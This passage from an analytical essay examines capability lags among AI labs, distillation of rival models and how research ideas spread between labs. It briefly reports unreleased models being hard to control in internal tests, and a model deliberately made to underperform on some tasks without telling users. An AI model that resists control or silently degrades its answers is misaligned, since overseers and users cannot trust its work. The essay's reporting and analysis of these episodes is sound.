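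The leaders were still close in the autumn. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a difference of less than two months. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm with its own index, rates the two models as tied. These leads are shorter than the 3 to 9 months assumed in *AI 2027*, although that scenario concerned models inside the labs.

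The lag of open models has changed little. Epoch AI estimated that it averaged three months and 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025, compared with the later figures of four months and 8 points.

Chinese labs make most of the leading open models, so their lag behind US labs is similar to that of open models. Epoch AI estimates that it averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14. In spring 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, rated DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI reported that the gap was widening, but The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points out that independent measures show a roughly constant gap.

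Estimates of the US lead over China in AI diverged when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Until then, US leaders had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). After the announcement, the newsletter Interconnects suggested three to five months, while Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, saw "a matter of weeks", as Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China could lag by up to nine months.

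Some reports give the gap as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. Converting these figures into months requires knowing how fast the underlying score rises. A percentage gap on the ECI would be meaningless because the scale has no natural zero.

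### What public scores leave out

The estimates for Kimi K3 differ mainly because they use different tests. scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

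K3's lag behind the US frontier is very uncertain even on one index. Epoch had tested K3 on only a few benchmarks, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Based on Epoch's May scores, the US frontier passed the bottom of that interval in December 2025 and the top in late April 2026, so the lag could be anywhere from under three months to just over seven.

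Developers can also train their models with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps for this reason, so public scores may understate how far they lag. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found a larger gap on some of its tests than on narrow cybersecurity tasks. He thinks open models can look strong while generalising less well.

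Models that a lab keeps to itself or to selected customers are a bigger problem for comparing idea stocks. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April for a limited group. scaling01 converts Anthropic's figures into an ECI score of about 161 for the model, higher than any public model in the table. Governments also affect release dates. OpenAI initially withheld GPT-5.6 from the public because the US government asked it to, according to the newsletter *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners*.

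Mythos Preview also shows why the direction of measurement matters. Epoch measures lag backward, as the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, while the lead in time defined earlier runs forward to when the follower will reach the leader's present level. The two are equal if the follower improves as the leader did, but the forward lag is longer if the follower improves more slowly. Extending the Chinese trend, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement (range 8.7 to 14.4) and over 12 months after Anthropic's staff first had it. That is more than twice K3's backward lag on the same index.

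### Why a constant lag proves little

If the lag had stayed at exactly seven months since 2023, that alone would not show that followers steadily copy the leader. In the earlier models, copying produces a constant lag, but so do completely separate stocks of knowledge if the labs have equal chips and follow the same growth equation.

The gap would also stay constant if labs shared all their ideas and the ratio of their compute didn't change. If efficiency triples each year and training compute grows four- to fivefold, as in the estimates cited earlier, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would then stay 10 to 11 months behind.

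The size of the lag is more informative than its constancy. If labs had separate stocks of ideas and r were 1, a lab that did a tenth of the leader's research every year would end up with a tenth of the ideas and a tenth of the chips. Its effective compute would be a hundredth of the leader's, putting it about 21 months behind. The measured Chinese lag is far shorter, which is some evidence that part of what US labs learn, or part of what their models can do, reaches Chinese labs. This evidence is not conclusive, because Chinese labs have plenty of researchers and all labs started from the same public research. The calculation gives no such evidence for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because if their chips are comparable, a close race would be expected with either separate or shared stocks.

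Changes in the lag after particular events would distinguish the explanations better:

| Event | Follower copies the leader | Separate stocks | One shared stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader makes a surprise breakthrough | Lag jumps, then shrinks back | Lag jumps and stays until the follower makes the discovery itself | Little change |
| Follower's compute halves relative to the leader's | Lag rises and settles at a higher level | Lag keeps rising for years | Lag rises once, by about three months |
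| Leader stops publishing | Lag rises, if papers were the source | No change | Lag starts to rise as the stock splits |
| Leader withholds its best model | Lag rises, if the follower learned from its outputs | No change | No change while ideas still circulate |

The case in the bottom row is hard to observe because public comparisons leave out withheld models. As a result, the measured lag can shrink while the true lag grows.

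Past events are only rough versions of these tests. The closest case to a surprise breakthrough is OpenAI's release of reasoning models in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek's R1 outscored one of them, o1-mini, but scored below the full o1. DeepSeek may already have been working on the same idea, and a follower starting from nothing would probably have needed longer.

The lag of open models grew by only a month while leading labs were publishing less. This change is within the error of the estimates, and a growing difference in compute could also explain it.

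Ahmed describes Chinese labs in late 2026 as facing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation at the same time, which makes the period a poor test of how a shift in compute affects their lag. If the lag does reach nine months, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase came from fewer chips and how much from less distillation.

### The ten-fold compute gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs with little compute can compensate with better software. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. A software improvement that helps every lab equally leaves the gap unchanged, so the essay looks for sources of efficiency that help poorer labs more.

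Labs with less compute are unlikely to catch up by inventing better methods. A shortage of chips may push a lab to try risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has produced some notable ones. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some innovations help most at large scale. Richer labs also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

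Copying rivals' methods doesn't favour poorer labs much, because large labs also learn from others. They read academic papers, study open models, and hire researchers from universities and smaller companies. A poorer lab that instantly understood a rival's new method would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the rival would keep improving in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying has not removed their need to do their own research.

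Epoch also cites a study in which a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. If that relationship held, a ten-fold increase in their spending would multiply the firm's market value by only 1.6 to 2. Epoch concedes that the study does not measure AI efficiency, and market value also depends on how many customers those other firms win.

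Epoch thinks distillation is the only route that helps poorer labs substantially more than richer ones. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows the gap several-fold but doesn't close it. Overall, it concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably cannot compete at the frontier.

Spillovers in both directions push labs towards a single shared stock of ideas, but a lab with ten times the compute would keep that advantage. A smaller lab's failure to close the compute gap is therefore not evidence that the leader has private ideas.

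Epoch's data also show that models can score almost the same on benchmarks despite a ten-fold difference in training compute. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. If efficiency triples each year, ordinary progress over that time explains only a factor of 1.7. The rest could come from distillation, training aimed at the benchmarks, or an error in the GPT-5 compute estimate, which Epoch labels speculative.

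Epoch also acknowledges that it lacks data on labs' total compute over time. It relies instead on the compute used for individual models, though the best models don't always use the most. By that measure, the gap between US and Chinese labs has grown somewhat. Epoch tentatively guesses that the gap in total compute has been stable, and that this is why the capability gap has been stable too. The rush to copy reasoning models also makes the trend harder to interpret. Epoch does not rule out that another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could let a lab with fewer resources catch up.

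It also expects that richer labs will be able to run more of the best AI systems on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. The trends of individual labs in July 2026 were a possible early sign of this. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 each for OpenAI and Moonshot. But Anthropic's figure falls to 18 without Mythos Preview, whose score is an estimate. And a few months later, OpenAI had the highest public score on the index.

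## Distillation: copying capability without the ideas

Distillation lets a lab raise its models' benchmark scores without finding out how the leader raised its own. The lab trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. This may partly explain why labs with a tenth of the leader's chips stay only months behind. Whether distillation stops a leader from pulling ahead depends on what rivals can do with the copied skills, particularly whether they can use them to speed up their own research.

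### From a teacher's answers to a student's weights

The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and has the teacher answer them. It throws out answers that fail a check, for instance those with the wrong final number. Then it trains the student to predict the remaining text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If x is the prompt and y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training reduces this quantity:

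loss = −Σ ln q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here q is the probability the student assigns to the next token in the teacher's answer. The loss falls as the student's predictions get closer to the teacher's text.

As Epoch AI points out, "distillation" originally meant only training a student model on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "so" a probability of 70% and "thus" 20%, the student is trained on both figures. A lab that buys access to a rival's model usually sees only the word the model produced. Over many unfiltered answers, the student still learns the same probabilities, because "so" appears in about 70% of them, but it needs more text.

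Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small case of distillation in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reports the case. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a developer pays for the answer to a hard question once and can then train on it repeatedly.

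Those 5,000 answers show how o1 handles a problem, but they don't include the practice tasks OpenAI trained it on, the rewards used in training, the experiments that failed, or the small tests its researchers used to predict what would work at full scale. A lab can use the answers to make a model that behaves more like o1, but not to work out what OpenAI should try next.

Skills and methods are not completely separate. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which provides the reward for trial-and-error training. Anthropic also describes labs using Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. Graders and tasks are part of a lab's training process, so in these cases the follower gets some of the data and environments it would otherwise have to build.

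### Better researchers with the same old methods

Earlier, a lab's automated research effort was proportional to K_i × A_i, its chips multiplied by its idea stock, because only its own ideas could make its AI researchers better. Distillation loosens that link. Let M_F be the quality of the follower's AI researchers, and let s be the share of the quality gap, in logarithms, that distillation closes:

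M_F = A_F^(1−s) × A_L^s

dA_F/dt = θ A_F^φ (K_F M_F)^λ

The leader's stock, A_L, affects the follower only through research effort. The term A_F^φ, which represents the help from past discoveries, still depends on the follower's own discoveries. When s = 1, the follower has AI researchers as good as the leader's, but they start from the follower's methods.

A student reaches a given capability with less compute than a model trained without a teacher, so an outside observer would probably see distillation as a rise in A_F. But most of that gain disappears once the follower tries to go beyond the teacher, which is why it makes sense to keep M_F separate.

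With equal chips, the equations imply that the lead in ideas widens only if r × (1 − s) is above 1, whereas without distillation r only had to be above 1. The table repeats the run in which p is 1.5, r is 2 and the follower starts 0.1 years behind, but with a follower that can distil the leader's newest model at once.

| Share of quality gap closed (s) | Lead in ideas at the start | After 1.9 years | After 1.99 years |
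|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 4.0 | 121 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Closing even a quarter of the quality gap removes most of the leader's advantage. When the follower copied ideas at a fixed rate, an accelerating leader eventually outran it. With distillation, the leader cannot do so once s reaches one half, because every improvement in its models also gives the follower a better teacher.

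Distillation does less to offset a shortage of chips. If the leader has k times the follower's chips, then even at s = 1 its lead in ideas approaches a factor of k^r, because the follower runs equally good researchers but fewer of them. If r = 2 and the leader has twice as many chips, it ends up with four times the follower's ideas.

### How much capability a student keeps

The best-documented experiment used a Chinese teacher model, DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek released this reasoning model in January 2025, along with smaller models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME (a mathematics competition for school students), MATH (a broader set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

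| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has many more parameters in total, so even the 32B student is much smaller than its teacher.

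The largest student keeps 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA. The smallest keeps 86% on MATH but only 36% on AIME, where the problems are harder. On GPQA, guessing alone would score 25% because each question has four options. The smallest student keeps about a fifth of R1's margin over guessing, though its raw score is nearly half of R1's.

DeepSeek needed little data for distillation. It used 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens, whereas developers pre-train large language models on trillions.

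Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary model would need several times as much pre-training compute to match a student on GPQA, and at least a hundred times as much on MATH. Epoch is suspicious of such a large difference and thinks results on a few benchmarks exaggerate the general benefit. The students also started from Qwen models, so part of their scores comes from Alibaba's earlier training.

Evidence on broader abilities is thinner. Olmo 3, an openly documented model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other techniques, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving. The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the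 time. However, OpenAI can use the teacher's full probabilities when it makes a mini model, and a competitor usually can't.

Epoch AI bases its guess of a several-fold saving on these cases. Using fewer tokens or parameters doesn't necessarily reduce compute by the same factor, and none of the comparisons isolates the effect of the teacher. A controlled experiment would train two copies of one base model with the same compute, one on a teacher's answers and one by trial and error, and score both on tests that neither developer had seen.

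The losses still follow a pattern. Mini models do worse at recalling facts, probably because a small network has less room to store them. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. A model usually also needs its own large-scale trial-and-error training to reason well across many kinds of task, so the follower still has to build the infrastructure for that. The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

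Epoch's guess gives a rough idea of s. If a lab has a tenth of the compute it needs and distillation cuts the requirement threefold, it closes 48% of the gap on a log scale, so s is 0.48. The lead between two labs with equal chips then widens only if r is above 1.9, which is roughly the estimate of r from papers on language models. If the reduction is only twofold, the threshold is 1.4. These figures treat a reduction in training compute as a gain in research quality. That is uncertain, because a student that matches its teacher on school mathematics may still be a much worse researcher.

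### The 2026 disputes

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude in breach of its terms of service.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, safer wording for politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

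The amount of text a lab collected depends on the length of the exchanges as well as their number. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggested 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, MiniMax would have collected at least 100 billion tokens, which Lambert thinks could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 billion, less than half of what it used to make R1's student models. Claude's answers would thus have been a small source of training text for DeepSeek, although a grade can be valuable even if it is only a few tokens long.

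Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax still had to train on the outputs it collected, but it didn't need to understand the new model before it began copying it.

The alleged scale grew during the year. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. By September, *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* (Tom's Hardware) put the number of training queries linked to Alibaba at 151 million.

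The US government made its own accusation on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development strategy and say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They also consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

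Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 37 days later, on 16 July. Moonshot could have added a final round of training on Fable 5's answers in that time, but it must have done most of the work on such a large model before Fable 5 launched.

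China's Ministry of Commerce called the charges groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson describes distillation as a common and neutral technique, accuses Washington of double standards, and says that some US companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Borrowing does go in both directions. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers are building products on Chinese open models. Anyone who downloads an open model can read its full output probabilities, so US labs can distil these models more thoroughly than Chinese labs can distil Claude.

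AsiaOne reports that officials from the two governments had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. The US Commerce Department warned that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but promised nothing specific. A US official familiar with the talks said Washington believes that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

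Reuters' review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents supports the claim that the practice is widespread. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers openly described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. But wide use doesn't show how much of a model's quality comes from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified its role in China's AI sector.

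Both sides also benefit from their version. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are. Chinese companies would rather their engineers got the credit. Most of the best open models are Chinese, and the measured lag of open models was about the same after the alleged campaigns began as before. This is some evidence against the view that distillation is the main reason for a narrowing gap, though without distillation the lag might have grown as chip controls tightened. The two people's description of distillation as one factor among several fits the evidence better than "main reason" or "core" does.

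### The fast follower

The fast-follower argument is that a rival can catch up with a leader that uses AI to build better AI. Suppose a leader's model helps to build a better one, which helps to build a third, and the leader then sells access to the third. A rival can use the third model to help build a fourth. The rival never paid for the research behind the earlier steps, so it reaches the same point for much less money.

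The rival could do this by renting the leader's model as a researcher, or by distilling it and running the student on its own chips. Either way, its AI researchers become nearly as good as the leader's, so s is close to 1. If the two labs have equal chips, the lead in ideas then shrinks towards zero. But the rival does not overtake the leader, because the leader has researchers at least as good and starts from better methods. To finish the fourth model first, the rival would have to spend the money it saved on more chips than the leader has, or find something the leader missed.

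The argument also depends on the leader letting competitors use its model for AI research. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing models, with some exceptions. The disputes of 2026 suggest that such terms do little to stop a determined company in another country.

A leader can instead make its model less helpful to competitors, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude Fable 5. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*, the company's documentation of 9 June described measures that made the model worse at some large language model development tasks, such as designing pre-training pipelines and AI chips. Users were not told when the measures applied, and Anthropic estimated that they affected 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that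 the measures were meant to keep out Chinese labs but provoked the fiercest reaction from Western researchers. Anthropic backtracked within two days (Dent, 2026, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*).

The measures may have worked as intended, but they also affected people whom Anthropic did not want to lose. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers, and Anthropic says it is developing ways to make outputs less useful for distillation without harming ordinary customers. Selectively degrading responses has the same weakness as the earlier measures, because a wrongly suspected customer gets worse answers and may never find out why.

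Hiding a model's reasoning deprives student models of the most instructive part of its answers. OpenAI shows users only summaries of its reasoning models' thinking, partly for this reason. The protection is incomplete because a rival can ask the model to explain a finished answer. Anthropic says that DeepSeek did this with Claude at scale and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Such an explanation may differ from the steps that produced the answer, but a student model can still learn from it if the explanation is sound.

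Usage limits would hinder a rival that wants to rent a research workforce much more than a rival that wants to distil a model. A million AI researchers, each writing 50 tokens a second, would take 80 seconds to produce 4 billion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used to make the models distilled from R1. A cap low enough to prevent distillation would therefore also shut out many ordinary businesses.

### Keeping the best models inside

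The remaining option is to withhold the model. In late November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. She reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some people at the companies want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new models altogether.

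The employees are concerned about safety because the models have been hard to control in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Keeping a model internal for any reason also prevents rivals from distilling it, while the lab that built it can still use it for research. Labs would give up that advantage if they stopped training instead.

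The further behind a rival is, the longer the leader has to hold a model back to keep the rival from gaining by distillation. In the run with a follower 0.1 years behind, if the leader releases each model more than 0.1 years after building it, the newest available teacher is no better than the follower's own model. Distillation then contributes nothing, and the lead grows as in the top row of the earlier table.

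A more distant follower still benefits from distillation, but the leader can reduce that benefit by delaying release. Suppose a lab is seven months behind, and distilling a brand-new model would close three quarters of the quality gap. If the leader holds its models back for three months, the follower can learn only from a model four months ahead of its own. At a steady rate of progress, the share of the full gap that distillation closes, s, falls from 0.75 to 0.43. With r = 2, that drop is enough to make the lead grow instead of shrink. If progress is accelerating, more than three sevenths of the improvement comes in the last three months, so s falls further.

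Withholding thus works best against the leader's closest competitors, who have the least to learn from its public models anyway. It also reduces the leader's sales, which may leave it with fewer chips. According to Mills, some people see a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and outsiders use them through products for business, science or mathematics. A rival could still distil what such a product does. If the product only proves theorems, the rival gets a better theorem prover but much less help designing its next model.

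## How ideas have moved: publication, imitation, hiring and theft

Distillation gives a rival some of a model's skills without the methods behind them. Those methods have spread when labs published them, rivals worked them out independently, researchers took them to new jobs, or a few employees copied files. Cases with known dates show roughly how long each route takes, which gives a rough idea of the diffusion rate, δ.

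### When labs published their best ideas

In June 2017, researchers at Google published the paper that introduced the transformer. In June 2018, OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used that design. OpenAI had spent part of the intervening year on its own research, which showed that a transformer trained to predict text could then learn other language tasks with little extra training.

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, measured how common such borrowing was. They took the ten publicly documented language models with the most training compute as of June 2023. They listed the main innovations in the field, traced each to the earliest paper that described it, and checked which ones the ten models used. The models used innovations from Google (not counting DeepMind) most often. They used OpenAI's innovations, which included training models to follow instructions,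 about a third as much, and Meta and DeepMind came next.

Despite Google's position in this ranking, by 2023 OpenAI had the strongest model and the largest known training run, that of GPT-4. Google had contributed more of the field's shared ideas than anyone else, and its competitors built on them without paying for the research.

The study cannot show how much of a lab's knowledge was shared, because it could not count secret methods. It also gives the transformer no more weight than a small adjustment used by just as many models. Repeating the study for the newest models would be hard, since leading labs now say little about how they build them.

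### The turn to secrecy

DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to figures reported by the news site Sifted. By 2025 it had become much more careful about what it published. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a Financial Times investigation in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

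According to the blogger Joshua Berkowitz, DeepMind replied that the rules save researchers from wasted effort and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts can be true, because a lab could publish hundreds of papers a year and still hold back the few that its competitors most want. The number of papers is a poor measure of the value of what a lab shares. Cottier and colleagues found that Google and Microsoft published the most between 2010 and 2023, while OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind had the most citations per paper.

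The embargo works like the fixed delay discussed earlier, so it would limit DeepMind's lead to six months if rivals could use each idea as soon as it was published. But this limit applies only to ideas that DeepMind eventually publishes. An embargo would have delayed the transformer paper until December 2017, while never publishing it would have left rivals to discover the design themselves.

Some Chinese labs have gone the other way. DeepSeek published two methods in 2024 that other developers soon took up. The first, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), makes trial-and-error training cheaper. Older methods train a second network to estimate how good an answer is likely to be, so that the model can tell whether it did better or worse than expected. GRPO instead has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares each with the group:

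advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1.7 and the wrong ones get −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely. DeepSeek described the method in February 2024, and Alibaba used it for a mathematics model that September.

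DeepSeek's other method, MLA (multi-head latent attention), saves memory when a model is running by compressing the intermediate results that a transformer stores for every token it has processed. DeepSeek published MLA in May 2024, and Moonshot used it in Kimi K2, released in July 2025.

US labs can use both methods too, so these papers add to the leader's knowledge as well as to other followers'. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders write that outsiders can also learn about many aspects of training from open-weight models, although developers keep some details secret, such as the mixture of training data.

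Companies can reverse these policies quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in an essay in July 2024. By April 2026, Epoch AI was describing reports that Meta's next models would be closed, at least at first. Baidu, a Chinese company that had been committed to closed models, opened its ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek released R1. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. The part of δ that comes from publication therefore depends largely on company policy, and a leader has the most to gain from reducing it.

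### One result, three labs

Rivals sometimes make the same discovery before anyone publishes it. In March 2022, DeepMind published a study of how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more text. Training compute is roughly six times the product of the number of parameters and the number of tokens, so with fixed compute, a larger model must train on less text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2.

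DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as its earlier Gopher, on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored higher with a similar amount of compute. Tadepalli counts this one-off correction to the balance between model size and training data among the easy gains in AI software.

Buck and Anders report that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the result before DeepMind published it. They do not say how long before, or how they know this. The two labs may have found it separately, or people may have brought it from one to the other. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper, so the two labs at least started from the same work.

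If the discoveries were separate, the industry did the research for one result up to three times, and the "secret sauce" study's method would count that result as shared progress. Secrecy probably protects this kind of finding least, because any lab planning an expensive training run has good reason to check how to divide the budget, and the experiments that answer the question are fairly obvious.

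### How a demonstration speeds copying

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is a clearer case of a lab keeping a breakthrough to itself. OpenAI released it in September 2024 but had been working on it, under the internal name Q*, since November 2023 at the latest. Buck and Anders therefore count ten months of secrecy. They have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew about the technique.

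Other labs copied o1 quickly after its release. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch also repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the approach within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, getting the method to work in an experiment took Anthropic much less time than building a product with it, since Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025, five months after o1.

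A public competitor appeared 14 months after November 2023, and OpenAI's silence accounts for ten of those months. Competitors were making their own discoveries during that time, some of them probably unknown to OpenAI, so OpenAI was not necessarily ten months ahead overall.

Scientists outside the industry have done something similar. In late 2020, DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods. An academic team knew that the system used attention (the mechanism at the centre of the transformer), that it used a single network to get from related protein sequences to a structure, and that the part producing the structure treated rotated copies of a molecule alike. The team did not know the detailed architecture or how DeepMind had trained the system.

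Within seven months the academic group had built RoseTTAFold. On one measure of accuracy, Epoch AI puts its score at 80.3%, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The group published its work on the same day in July 2021 that DeepMind released the details of AlphaFold 2. It had come close without those details, but not having them may explain the gap of about ten points.

Epoch calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other athletes ran a mile in under four minutes soon after Roger Bannister first did in 1954. A lab that knows a thing is possible will put more effort into it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lab can think of ten approaches to a problem and needs a month to test each one. It believes there is only a 20% chance that any of them works. It will spend ten months if none works and an average of 5.5 months if one does. The lab therefore expects to spend 9.1 months for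 a one-in-five chance of success, or about 45 months per success.

If a rival then demonstrates a solution, the lab becomes certain that one of its ten approaches works. The expected time per success drops to 5.5 months, an eightfold saving, although the lab has learned nothing about the method. If it also learns enough to rule out all but two approaches, the expected time drops to 1.5 months. RoseTTAFold's developers had both advantages. The saving would be smaller if the rival's solution might not be among the ten approaches.

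A lab can keep its methods secret while selling a product, but the sale shows other labs that the product works. The lab can only delay this by releasing the product later. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck and Anders, who think labs now face too much competition to wait that long. They add that a lab confident of a large lead could do so again.

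Failures spread more slowly because competitors can't learn about them from a product launch. Buck and Anders think OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up trial-and-error training on long tasks would not by itself produce massive gains.

### What people take to a new job

California law voids most non-compete agreements, so a researcher can leave one lab there and start at a competitor the following week. Most leading US labs are in California, within a short drive of each other. Courts in many other places, including Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, will enforce a reasonable non-compete.

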